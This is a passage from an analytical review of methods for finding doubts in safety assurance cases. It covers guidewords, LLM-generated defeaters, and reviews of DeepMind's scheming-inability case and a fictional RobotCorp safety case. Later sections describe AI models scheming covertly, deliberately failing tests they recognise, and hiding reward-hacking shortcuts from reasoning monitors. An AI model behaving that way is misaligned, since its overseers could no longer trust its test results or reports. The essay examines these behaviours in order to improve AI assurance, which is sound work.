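Eliminative argumentation has had more practical use than the guideword analysis. One public example is an argument of just over 500 elements about the machine protection system of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN. In *Using GPT-4 Turbo To Automatically Identify Defeaters In Assurance Cases*, Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues count 105 potential defeaters in this argument and reproduce 18 of them, from eight randomly chosen fragments. They add two from an air traffic control system.

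One claim in the collider's argument is that when the beam is no longer safe, the message reaches the system that dumps it in less than 100 microseconds. The four doubts about this claim are:

- Damage to the communication loop interferes with the message.
- The message travels too slowly.
- A controller loses power, so the message isn't sent or received.
- The original warning takes more than 70 microseconds to reach the controller.

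A SHARD analyst could have reached all four from the guidewords "omission" and "late". The other examples also fit SHARD guidewords, since an electromagnetic field outside its tolerance is a wrong "value" and dumping the beam for no reason is "commission".

All 20 defeaters describe something going wrong in the system or its operation. None is about engineers testing the wrong version or misreading a result. Shahandashti and colleagues label 16 of them rebutting, two undercutting and two undermining, but the two "undermining" ones are about a possible malfunction in a magnet or its power supply, not about whether the evidence is sound. In these examples, somebody seems to have found the doubts by thinking about failures and then sorted them into types, not very reliably. The sample includes only 18 of the collider's 105 defeaters, so the rest may be more varied.

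Two NASA engineers, Graydon and Lehman, noticed the same overlap in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (2025). They observe that published defeaters are sometimes just failure conditions, such as a power failure, and ask whether the search for defeaters adds to ordinary safety analysis or replaces it, and what it costs. If the FMEA already lists the power failure, putting it into the argument as a defeater may make the argument clearer but doesn't find a new problem.

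The overlap also makes Hawkins and Kelly's idea look more useful, because their guidewords are meant to find faults in the argument rather than in the machine. But applying seven guidewords to each of 500 elements would produce 3,500 questions, which would take nearly 60 hours to discuss at a minute each.

### What practitioners report

Simon Diemert and Jeff Joyce of Critical Systems Labs, a Canadian safety consultancy, have published a practitioners' account of eliminative argumentation. They know the method well, but they have a commercial interest in it because their company develops Socrates, a software tool for building such arguments.

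The air traffic example also comes from industry, from a safety case that Raytheon Canada developed for the system used by Nav Canada, which runs the country's air traffic control. Each aircraft has an identifying code, and if two aircraft in the same airspace share one, the system could attach radar data to the wrong aircraft. The safety case includes the claim that no two aircraft share a code for longer than a set time. One doubt about this claim is that an aircraft might arrive with a code already in use and not get a new one quickly enough. This doubt is specific enough for an engineer to investigate, and whoever wrote it clearly understood how aircraft enter the airspace.

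QNX, which makes operating systems for safety-critical products such as cars and medical devices, has described using eliminative argumentation in certification. It was describing its own product, and companies have little reason to publicise the doubts their method missed. A certificate also shows only that an assessor accepted the case, not that eliminative argumentation found doubts another method would have missed.

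There is still little systematic evidence from practice. In *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases*, Diemert (2026) writes that little is known about how far practitioners have adopted methods for assessing confidence. Diemert interviewed practitioners and drew up requirements for a new method, including criteria for when to stop and a limit on effort. The resulting language, Certus, lets people express their belief in a claim in words such as "very high". Rules then combine these beliefs, and any defeaters, into an overall belief about the safety case.

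Certus addresses one complaint about counting eliminated doubts by letting a reviewer treat some doubts as more serious than others. Diemert used a case study and several analyses to evaluate it, examining properties such as its sensitivity to changed inputs and its ability to handle large arguments. These properties are useful, but Certus works only on the doubts that people enter.

In 2026, Gohar and colleagues still described the handling of defeaters as largely ad hoc. An earlier proposal, *Supporting Assurance Case Development Using Generative AI*, acknowledges that eliminative argumentation doesn't guarantee that engineers will find all the relevant defeaters, and suggests asking a language model for more.

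### Early tests of language models

The first tests, in 2024, mostly measured whether a model could reproduce doubts that people had already written down. *CoDefeater* (2024) describes a test of GPT-3.5 with an open prompt that named no types of defeater. The researchers had two reference lists, one of 103 defeaters and one of 20. Graydon and Lehman report that, on the collider's argument, human assessors judged that the model had completely identified more than half of the defeaters. It also produced five new ones. It was weaker when a doubt depended on an unstated assumption, and engineers are likely to overlook those doubts too.

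Shahandashti and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo the same year, using the 20 defeaters described above as their reference list. They defined all three types in the prompt and told the model to go through the argument one element at a time. They tried the prompt with and without a worked example, and with and without background information about the system. Two assessors then rated how reasonable the model's defeaters were.

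| | Neither | Example only | Background only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar wording to the reference list (maximum 1) | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Overlapping phrases (maximum 1) | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Similar meaning (maximum 1) | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Assessors' rating (1 = totally reasonable, 5 = unreasonable) | 4.72 | 2.94 | 4.00 | 3.89 |

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) reports that when the model was given only the definitions, assessors thought the defeaters it produced were almost entirely unreasonable. Its answers to the team's earlier questions had nonetheless shown a very good understanding of the notation. The definitions covered where a doubt could go, but not what one looks like. A single example helped most, in which the claim is that a light turns on and the doubt is that the bulb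 is defective.

This fits the view that types alone don't generate good doubts, but the evidence is weak. There were only nine argument fragments, the two assessors agreed only moderately, and adding background information to the example made the ratings worse. The similarity scores are also hard to trust, because similarity of meaning barely changed between the first two columns while the assessors' opinions changed a great deal.

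### Asking engineers whether the doubts are useful

Scoring a model against a reference list gives it no credit for good doubts that the list omits. Viger, Murphy and colleagues (2024) therefore asked the developers of two safety arguments to judge the defeaters that GPT-4 generated. One argument was for the collider, and the other was for a cruise control system that adjusts a car's speed to the traffic. The developers confirmed 25% of the 171 defeaters, or about 43, as reasonable doubts or errors in the argument.

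Some of those may have been doubts the developers already had in mind. A later user study in *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) gives a better idea of what the model added. Eight practitioners used the tool while developing safety arguments and added about 32% of the tool's defeaters to their arguments. About 23% of defeaters came only from the practitioners and about 30% only from the model.

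If those are shares of one combined list, the people and the model both found the other 47%. People then found 70 of every 100 defeaters and the model found 77. Capture-recapture would put the total at

70 × 77 / 47 ≈ 115,

so about 15 would remain for every 100 found. This is probably too low, for the reason that applied to HAZOP teams: some doubts are easy for everybody to find. The people and the model weren't working independently either.

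Viger also reviewed the quality of the 171 defeaters from the earlier study. About 52% gave concrete information on what was wrong, where it was and why it mattered, and about 5% could not be repaired, for instance because they were irrelevant or incoherent. Viger's example of a useless defeater is that there might be an unconsidered factor somewhere in the cruise control argument. This is true of any argument and, like the guideword "other than", is too general to suggest a specific doubt.

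Viger argues that mistakes matter less here than in other uses of language models, because a made-up defeater causes false doubt, not false confidence. That is right about any single defeater, but an engineer who receives a long list may overlook whatever it leaves out, as the students did with the incomplete fault tree. The practitioners found the tool especially useful as a check after they had made a first attempt themselves, and using it in that order should reduce this danger.

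Graydon and Lehman found 14 works up to May 2025 on language models and assurance arguments, six of which proposed using the models to generate defeaters, but the evidence did not persuade them. Where researchers had compared a model's output with human work, the examples predated the model's training cut-off, so the model might have been reproducing text from its training data. Most of the examples came from small academic arguments that leave out much of what a real aircraft project requires. Some researchers had also given a model a lower score for producing the wrong number of defeaters, although nobody knows what the right number is.

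Graydon and Lehman are sceptical partly because they think language models only reproduce patterns from their training data. That view fits the models of late 2026 poorly, but their objections to the tests still hold because those objections would apply to a model of any ability.

### Reviewers disagree about what makes a good doubt

Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, measured how far the human reviewers in Viger's data agreed. Two reviewers had scored three parts of each defeater: what the flaw is, where it is and why it matters. Each part got 0 if it was missing or didn't comply with the format, 1 if generic and 2 if specific and reasonable. The table gives Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

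| Part of the defeater | Cruise control | Collider |
|---|---|---|
| Where | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| What | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Why | −0.02 | 0.15 |

For "why" in the cruise control argument, the reviewers gave the same score to 42 of 75 defeaters, or 56%, while chance alone would have produced about 57%. Kappa tends to be low when both reviewers give most items the top score, as they did here, so this doesn't mean their judgements were worthless. In both arguments the reviewers agreed least about why a doubt mattered and most about where it pointed, which is the part the defeater types help with.

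Rohlinger and colleagues then trained a program on defeaters the reviewers had agreed on and tested it on the disputed ones. They report an average F1 score of 0.84, where F1 combines the share of a program's answers that are right with the share of the right answers it finds, and 1 is perfect. That figure appears to count a match with either reviewer as correct. The program scored between 0.43 and 0.69 when compared with one reviewer at a time.

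Such a program might filter out badly written defeaters, but it can't check whether a well-written one is true or whether the engineers had already thought of it. Its measure of "completeness" is whether a defeater includes the required parts, not whether the search found all the doubts.

### Typed prompts against open ones

These studies don't show whether naming the defeater types helps a language model. *CoDefeater* used an open prompt and Shahandashti and colleagues always defined the types, but the two studies also used different models and scored the results differently. Viger and colleagues used three kinds of prompt, based on background information, generic doubts and challenges specific to the argument. Rohlinger and colleagues describe all three but don't report separate scores for each.

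The gap is partly due to researchers' choice of method. According to *LLMs as Judges* (2025), most studies of model-generated defeaters rely on eliminative argumentation, so they start from its defeater types and seldom test an alternative.

Viger's team has published all 171 defeaters and their ratings, along with software for generating more. Someone could run the same current model on a new, unpublished argument with an open prompt, with the three types and with Hawkins and Kelly's guidewords, and have the developers judge the results without knowing which prompt produced them. Graydon and Lehman also suggest comparing language models with people using a checklist. If the models have learned common patterns of defeaters, a checklist of those patterns might work just as well.

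## Prompts for doubts about AI safety claims

In August 2026, Barrett and colleagues proposed six guidewords for reviewers of AI safety cases, as part of a test for people who decide whether to deploy an AI system. They had not tried the guidewords out when they published them. The idea resembles Hawkins and Kelly's guideword analysis of safety arguments, but the words and purpose differ. Reviewers have had more practice with other prompts, including the steps of one long external review and questions about whether a safety case is coherent.

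### Six guidewords in 90 minutes

*Understanding* (Bloomfield, 2026) proposed using "designed friction" (deliberate pauses and demands for explanation) to stop decision-makers from approving safety cases they don't understand. For example, reviewers might receive a plausible document with a logical flaw, or have to defend the safety case without automated help.

The August paper turns this into specific tests for a fictional company, RobotCorp, whose robots share a workspace with people. RobotCorp wants an AI coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write software for its products. Over 12 weeks, a team of four, supported by a team leader and Bloomfield, drafted a safety case for the agent and devised tests for the decision-maker.

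One of these tests checks how well the decision-maker understands the system and its surroundings. The decision-maker has 90 minutes, without automated help, to examine both using the guidewords "No", "Partial", "Wrong Level", "Deferred", "Assumed" and "As-If", and to write down any doubts that aren't already on record. An expert then judges the list. To pass, the decision-maker needs at least two that are both new and credible.

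The test lists the six words without defining them, and they don't appear in Bloomfield's April paper. "No" and "Partial" look like the "no" and "part of" in ordinary HAZOP. "Assumed" presumably covers anything people have taken for granted, and "As-If" may cover cases where one thing stands in for another. "Wrong Level" is harder to guess. One reviewer might look for evidence about a single component that supports a claim about the whole system, while another might look for an agent with too high a level of access. HAZOP teams sometimes disagree about what their guidewords mean even though the meanings are published, so reviewers would probably need definitions before they could compare results.

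Time is a problem too. Barrett and colleagues suggest applying the guidewords to every claim, item of evidence, assumption and simplification in the material behind a decision. RobotCorp's draft safety case has more than 30 claims. At a minute per guideword, the claims alone would take over three hours. In 90 minutes a reviewer could cover only

90 / 6 = 15

parts of the argument, and would have to choose which ones.

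The pass mark also makes this more a test of the person than of the safety case. Finding two new doubts suggests that the decision-maker can think critically about the system, but it doesn't show how many doubts remain. A mediocre reviewer could easily find two in a careless safety case, and a very good reviewer might fail because colleagues had already recorded every credible doubt.

The team devised these tests but didn't run them, so the paper's table of 18 defeaters doesn't show what the six guidewords would have added. Those defeaters came from checks of the argument's logic, a review of doubts about an earlier safety case, a group brainstorm and the drafting itself. Eleven concern an argument, taken from Google DeepMind, that the model is unable to scheme (covertly pursue aims its developers didn't intend). Four concern RobotCorp's controls, and three concern the overall structure.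 One of those three is that nobody had worked out why the target for unacceptable harm should be a probability of 1 in 10,000.

### Does the safety case hang together?

Barrett and colleagues also provide a separate set of prompts about coherence.

| Kind of coherence | What the reviewer asks |
|---|---|
| Narrative | Does the written account agree with itself and with the technical argument? |
| Whole-case | Do any parts contradict each other, or does evidence for one part weaken another? |
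| Ontological | Do the key terms have definitions, and do they mean the same thing to specialists in different fields? |
| Social | Do the accounts for different roles and subsystems fit together? |
| Pathological | Does the case hang together only because somebody left out awkward facts, dissenting experts or part of the system? |

Pathological coherence means that a safety case fits together too well, whereas with the first four kinds the reviewer looks for parts that don't fit. One team member, writing as the decision-maker, found nothing obvious missing from RobotCorp's controls and wrote, "The total completeness here makes me wary."

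Some of these prompts were tried, unlike the guideword sweep. The whole-case questions showed that the safety case still relied partly on DeepMind's argument, although the team had elsewhere called that argument flawed. The team had also changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to keep paying for safety work on it, but nobody had compared the costs with the benefits. The ontological questions showed that "stealth" and "basic situational awareness" were not adequately defined.

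The team found no pathological coherence. This result is hard to interpret because the team was checking its own work, and people who have smoothed over an awkward fact have trouble noticing that they did so.

A comparison with another field was more productive. A scheming AI agent is somewhat like a disloyal employee, so the team compared its safety case with guidance on insider risk from Britain's National Protective Security Authority. The team found that the safety case didn't cover whether the agent might influence employees or help an outsider gain access, and contained little about what might motivate an agent to cause harm. The team thought that, with more time, these gaps might have changed the design as well as the argument. The prompt worked because security specialists already had an account of how insiders do damage, so this was another use of a list drawn from experience.

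The team also searched for "felicitous falsehoods", the philosopher Catherine Elgin's term for simplifications that aren't strictly true but help people understand something, such as a frictionless surface in physics. It tested four candidates from DeepMind's argument, and none qualified. Three lacked evidence and became defeaters, and the fourth concerned a part of the argument the team had already replaced. One of the three treated an AI's ability to act covertly as equivalent to a human's. A reviewer might have found the same doubt by using "As-If".

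### What reviewers found in DeepMind's safety case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* is the best available record of people searching a real AI safety argument in several ways. DeepMind's argument has a simple logical form. Let *H* mean that the model causes severe harm, *S* that it can act as covertly as a highly skilled human, and *A* that it has at least basic awareness of its own situation. The argument is

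*H* → (*S* and *A*)

not (*S* and *A*)

therefore not *H*.

The premises guarantee the conclusion, so a reviewer has to attack one of them or the evidence for it.

The six reviewers first read the safety case separately and wrote down their doubts, without following a procedure. They then spent about six weeks on structured steps.

| Step | What the reviewers found |
|---|---|
| First reading | Many of the later concerns in rough form |
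| Checking the scope | No definition of "severe harm", and no clear account of where Google would use the model |
| Modelling the system | Eleven components, only one of which was the language model that DeepMind had tested |
| Tracing routes to harm | Routes that need neither covert skill nor situational awareness, such as an employee giving the model too much access by mistake |
| Checking the logic | A published list of 20 defeaters, ten of which DeepMind had already noted |
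| Weighing the evidence | Nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness were variations on one task |
| Writing counter-cases | Three arguments that DeepMind had relied too much on its tests, on human oversight, and on evidence about the product without evidence about the organisation |

The reviewers challenged the first premise with two real accidents, neither of which required anyone to act covertly. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

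Two facts weaken these examples as evidence. Knight Capital's loss was under half the $1 billion that the reviewers had chosen as the threshold for severe harm, and both accidents were mistakes, whereas most of DeepMind's text is about deliberate scheming. The examples are stronger evidence against the headline claim that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", because that claim didn't mention scheming. The reviewers had already objected that it was broader than the argument for it.

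The reviewers weighed the evidence using a version of the confirmation measures described earlier. They concluded that it gave moderate support to narrow claims about the tests themselves, but only weak support to claims about what the model could do in real use. The two people who did this work found the process valuable because it made them look at the evidence from different angles, but said its outputs weren't directly useful.

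The first reading wasn't a fair control, so the table can't be read as a comparison between unstructured and structured review. The reviewers had spent the previous week studying the method they would later use, and the same people carried out the later steps. They also report that the first reading worked well only when they combined everyone's notes, and that people with more experience of AI and safety work found more.

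The first reading also produced four points that the structured steps never developed:

- The safety case considered whether the model could scheme, but not whether it was inclined to.
- It treated the ability to scheme as all or nothing, although a model might have part of it.
- A model doesn't need to act covertly if nobody is monitoring it effectively.
- The argument claimed that the model was incapable of severe harm, but seemed to depend on human oversight.

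A few months later, the fourth was one of Barrett and colleagues' main reasons why RobotCorp couldn't rely on DeepMind's safety case. A customer who buys the model doesn't also get Google's oversight, so an argument that depends on that oversight can't be carried over. Somebody had noticed this doubt on first reading, but the reviewers set it aside during the structured review, probably for lack of time. Reviewers can recover such doubts with little effort by going back to their first notes at the end, as these reviewers did.

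### Checklists and residual doubts

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* takes a more traditional approach, with a checklist for reviewing arguments that a model can't help cyberattackers much. Some questions concern faulty reasoning. For instance, does a key term such as "uplift" change its meaning partway through the argument, or did the designers of a test assume the conclusion it was supposed to support? Other questions concern the future, such as whether attackers will become more skilled. The paper also warns about psychological biases, such as a developer choosing tests that are unlikely to bring out a dangerous ability.

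A reviewer can use these questions with little training, but most of the questions about reasoning are not specific to AI and would apply equally well to a safety case for a bridge. The questions about attackers and tests relate more closely to what is new about AI.

The paper recommends searching in stages. The team that wrote the safety case starts by looking for its own mistakes, partly by imagining that the case has failed and asking why. Colleagues who didn't work on it then look for more, followed by people from outside the organisation. After each stage the team revises the argument. The paper cites an external review of a missile defence system in which the reviewers discovered a risk of accidental launch. One participant attributed the discovery partly to the reviewers' different mindset.

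If the team can't resolve a doubt, they record it as a residual doubt and estimate how much it matters. Residual doubts can come from the kind of argument, such as one that makes its conclusion likely but not certain, or from the type and quality of the evidence. The paper says that residual doubts are expected to be minor, but that many of the defeaters in its cyberattack example might be significant.

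Small residual doubts can add up quickly. The paper considers a fragment of a safety case with seven parts, all of which have to be right. If the parts are independent and people are 95% confident in each, their confidence in the whole fragment is only

0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70.

To be 95% confident in the fragment, someone would need about 99.3% confidence in each of its seven parts. A full safety case has many more parts, and it is hard to see how anyone could justify such precise confidence in judgements about future attackers.

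As an experiment, the researchers had a small language model, GPT-4o mini, play a panel of 50 experts and estimate the probability that each of eight known defeaters would hold. Seven of the averages fell between 62% and 73%. When they repeated the process ten times, the estimates usually changed by only a few percentage points. The method is easy to reproduce, but agreement between copies of one model is weak evidence that the estimates are right. The panel also could only assess doubts that somebody had already listed.

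### Hazard methods applied to AI systems

Engineers can also apply HAZOP, FMEA or STPA directly to a system that contains an AI model. This differs from using a language model to carry out a HAZOP, as Fulford and colleagues did. In slides from the science division of Britain's Health and Safety Executive, Chambers (2025) warns that HAZOP and FMECA, a close relative of FMEA, were meant for conventional systems that behave predictably, and may not deal adequately with the new risks of AI. Leveson similarly complains that older methods rest on outdated assumptions about accidents.

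Parts of the DeepMind review show how useful the older methods can be. The reviewers' model of the system resembles the control structure in STPA, with people who assign tasks, people who review the results, and software that limits what the language model can do. They recommend that other reviewers ask developers for such a control structure. They also list ways each component could fail, much as an FMEA analyst would. The table gives some of these in shortened form.

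| Component | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| People who approve changes | They don't notice that a change is harmful |
| Instructions and background given to the model | They include sensitive data or accidentally encourage unsafe actions |
| The model's memory | It keeps sensitive data that other copies of the model can read |
| The language model itself | Its abilities do damage when the conditions of use are unsafe |

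An engineer could act on the first three rows, but the last is much vaguer. The reviewers could describe how an approval process or a memory store should work, and so how it might fail, but they had no comparable description of the language model.

HAZOP needs a design intent, which is much easier to state for a fuel hose than for a language model. A developer can say that a model should be honest and helpful but can't write down the right answer to every request, so a team can't list every departure from what the developer intended. Training also doesn't guarantee that the model will behave as the developer wanted. Barrett and colleagues think people should treat models trained with current methods as systems whose learned goals nobody can fully inspect or list.

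FMEA has a related problem because it relies on records of similar parts. A new model may have abilities that no earlier model had, so past failures are a weaker guide. Its abilities can also change after the analysis if developers give it new tools or more memory. RobotCorp's draft therefore ties the claim to a particular model version, set of permissions and supporting software. If any of these changes, the agent can't add code to the product until it passes the tests again.

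Another difficulty is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently because of it. Suppose a model without some dangerous skill fails a test of that skill 99% of the time, while a model with the skill fails 10% of the time. A failed test is then 9.9 times as likely from a model without the skill, which makes it fairly good evidence. Now suppose a skilled model recognises the test half the time and fails on purpose whenever it does. It will fail

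0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55

or 55% of the time. The ratio drops to 0.99 / 0.55 = 1.8, and the same test result now says very little. A pressure gauge can be wrong, but an engineer doesn't usually have to worry that the tank knows when someone is reading it.

DeepMind had acknowledged that its model might underperform deliberately, but the reviewers objected that the safety case contained no argument for ruling this out. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, say more generally that testing alone isn't enough for assurance. Barrett and colleagues add that an AI agent inside a company may help write the documents and tools that people use to judge it. Reviewers of a safety case then have to ask who or what produced each piece of evidence.

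### Dividing up the argument instead

Prompts for doubts about a safety case's argument don't need a full account of the model's behaviour, so reviewers can use them even if the model has no complete design. The prompts apply to the safety case, a document that people wrote and that a reviewer can divide into claims, evidence and the steps between them.

RobotCorp's draft shows how useful this can be. Its top claim is that the chance of unacceptable harm over three months is below 1 in 10,000. The authors divide this equally between harm that involves human malice and harm that doesn't, then divide the second half equally between scheming and mistakes. The shares add up correctly:

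1/20,000 + 1/40,000 + 1/40,000 = 1/10,000.

The paper then divides scheming into harm through the code in RobotCorp's products and harm through the company's other systems. It claims that the risk from product code is below 1 in 40,000, but that is the entire allowance for scheming, so nothing is left for the other systems. The paper notes that it hasn't yet set the shares at this level, so the gap is unfinished work and not a hidden mistake. A reviewer can still find it by checking one step of the argument, without knowing how the agent works.

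Doubts about the link between evidence and claim are harder to find this way. Suppose, for example, that a developer wants to stop a model from taking shortcuts, meaning ways to get credit for a task without doing it properly. The developer accidentally applies the penalty to the reasoning the model writes as it works through a problem. The number of shortcuts the model openly discusses then falls by 60%.

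Someone might infer that the model is taking fewer shortcuts. The illustrative grid below tests that inference with the three types of defeater and the six guidewords. The guidewords have no published definitions, so the meanings in the first column are guesses.

| Guideword and assumed meaning | Rebutting: the model doesn't take fewer shortcuts | Undermining: the 60% figure is wrong | Undercutting: fewer mentions needn't mean fewer shortcuts |
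|---|---|---|---|
| No (something is missing) | The number of shortcuts didn't fall at all | Nobody checked the counts by hand | With a penalty on mentions, the count says nothing about shortcuts |
| Partial (something covers only part) | Shortcuts fell in some kinds of task but rose more in others | The count left out some of the written reasoning | The count covers only the shortcuts that the model mentions |
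| Wrong Level (it applies to something larger or smaller) | There are fewer shortcuts per task, but the model does more tasks | One shortcut can count several times if the model keeps mentioning it | One training run may not represent the finished model |
| Deferred (it happens later) | The model waits and takes more shortcuts after training | The count stopped before the run ended | The link holds early in training but breaks down later |
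| Assumed (nobody checked it) | – | The counting method misses new ways of describing a shortcut | The model may now mention a smaller share of its shortcuts |
| As-If (one thing stands in for another) | – | The count includes shortcuts that the model discussed but didn't take | The inference treats silence as if it meant no shortcut |

Now suppose the developer checks what the model did as well as what it wrote. The model took 100 shortcuts before the penalty and 100 after it, but the number it mentioned fell from 90 to 36, a 60% drop.

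The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 10% to 64%. This rise is an undercutting defeater because it removes the reason for relying on the count of mentions, though it doesn't by itself prove that the model took as many shortcuts as before.

Four of the six entries in the last column lead to much the same doubt, but this may overstate how effective the grid is, because a grid is easy to fill in when the answer is already known. Someone who had seen only the 60% fall might have put a dash beside "As-If", or spent most of their time on counting errors. Knowing the answer may also have influenced the choice of meanings for the guidewords. A plain question such as "How could mentions fall if shortcuts didn't?" leads to the same doubt without a grid.

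A fairer test would give reviewers the first half of a story like this one and see whether they ask about the second half. Some reviewers would use the grid and others an open question, and none would already know the ending. A reviewer who raised the right doubt would still need evidence to settle it, such as a count of shortcuts based on what the model did rather than what it wrote.
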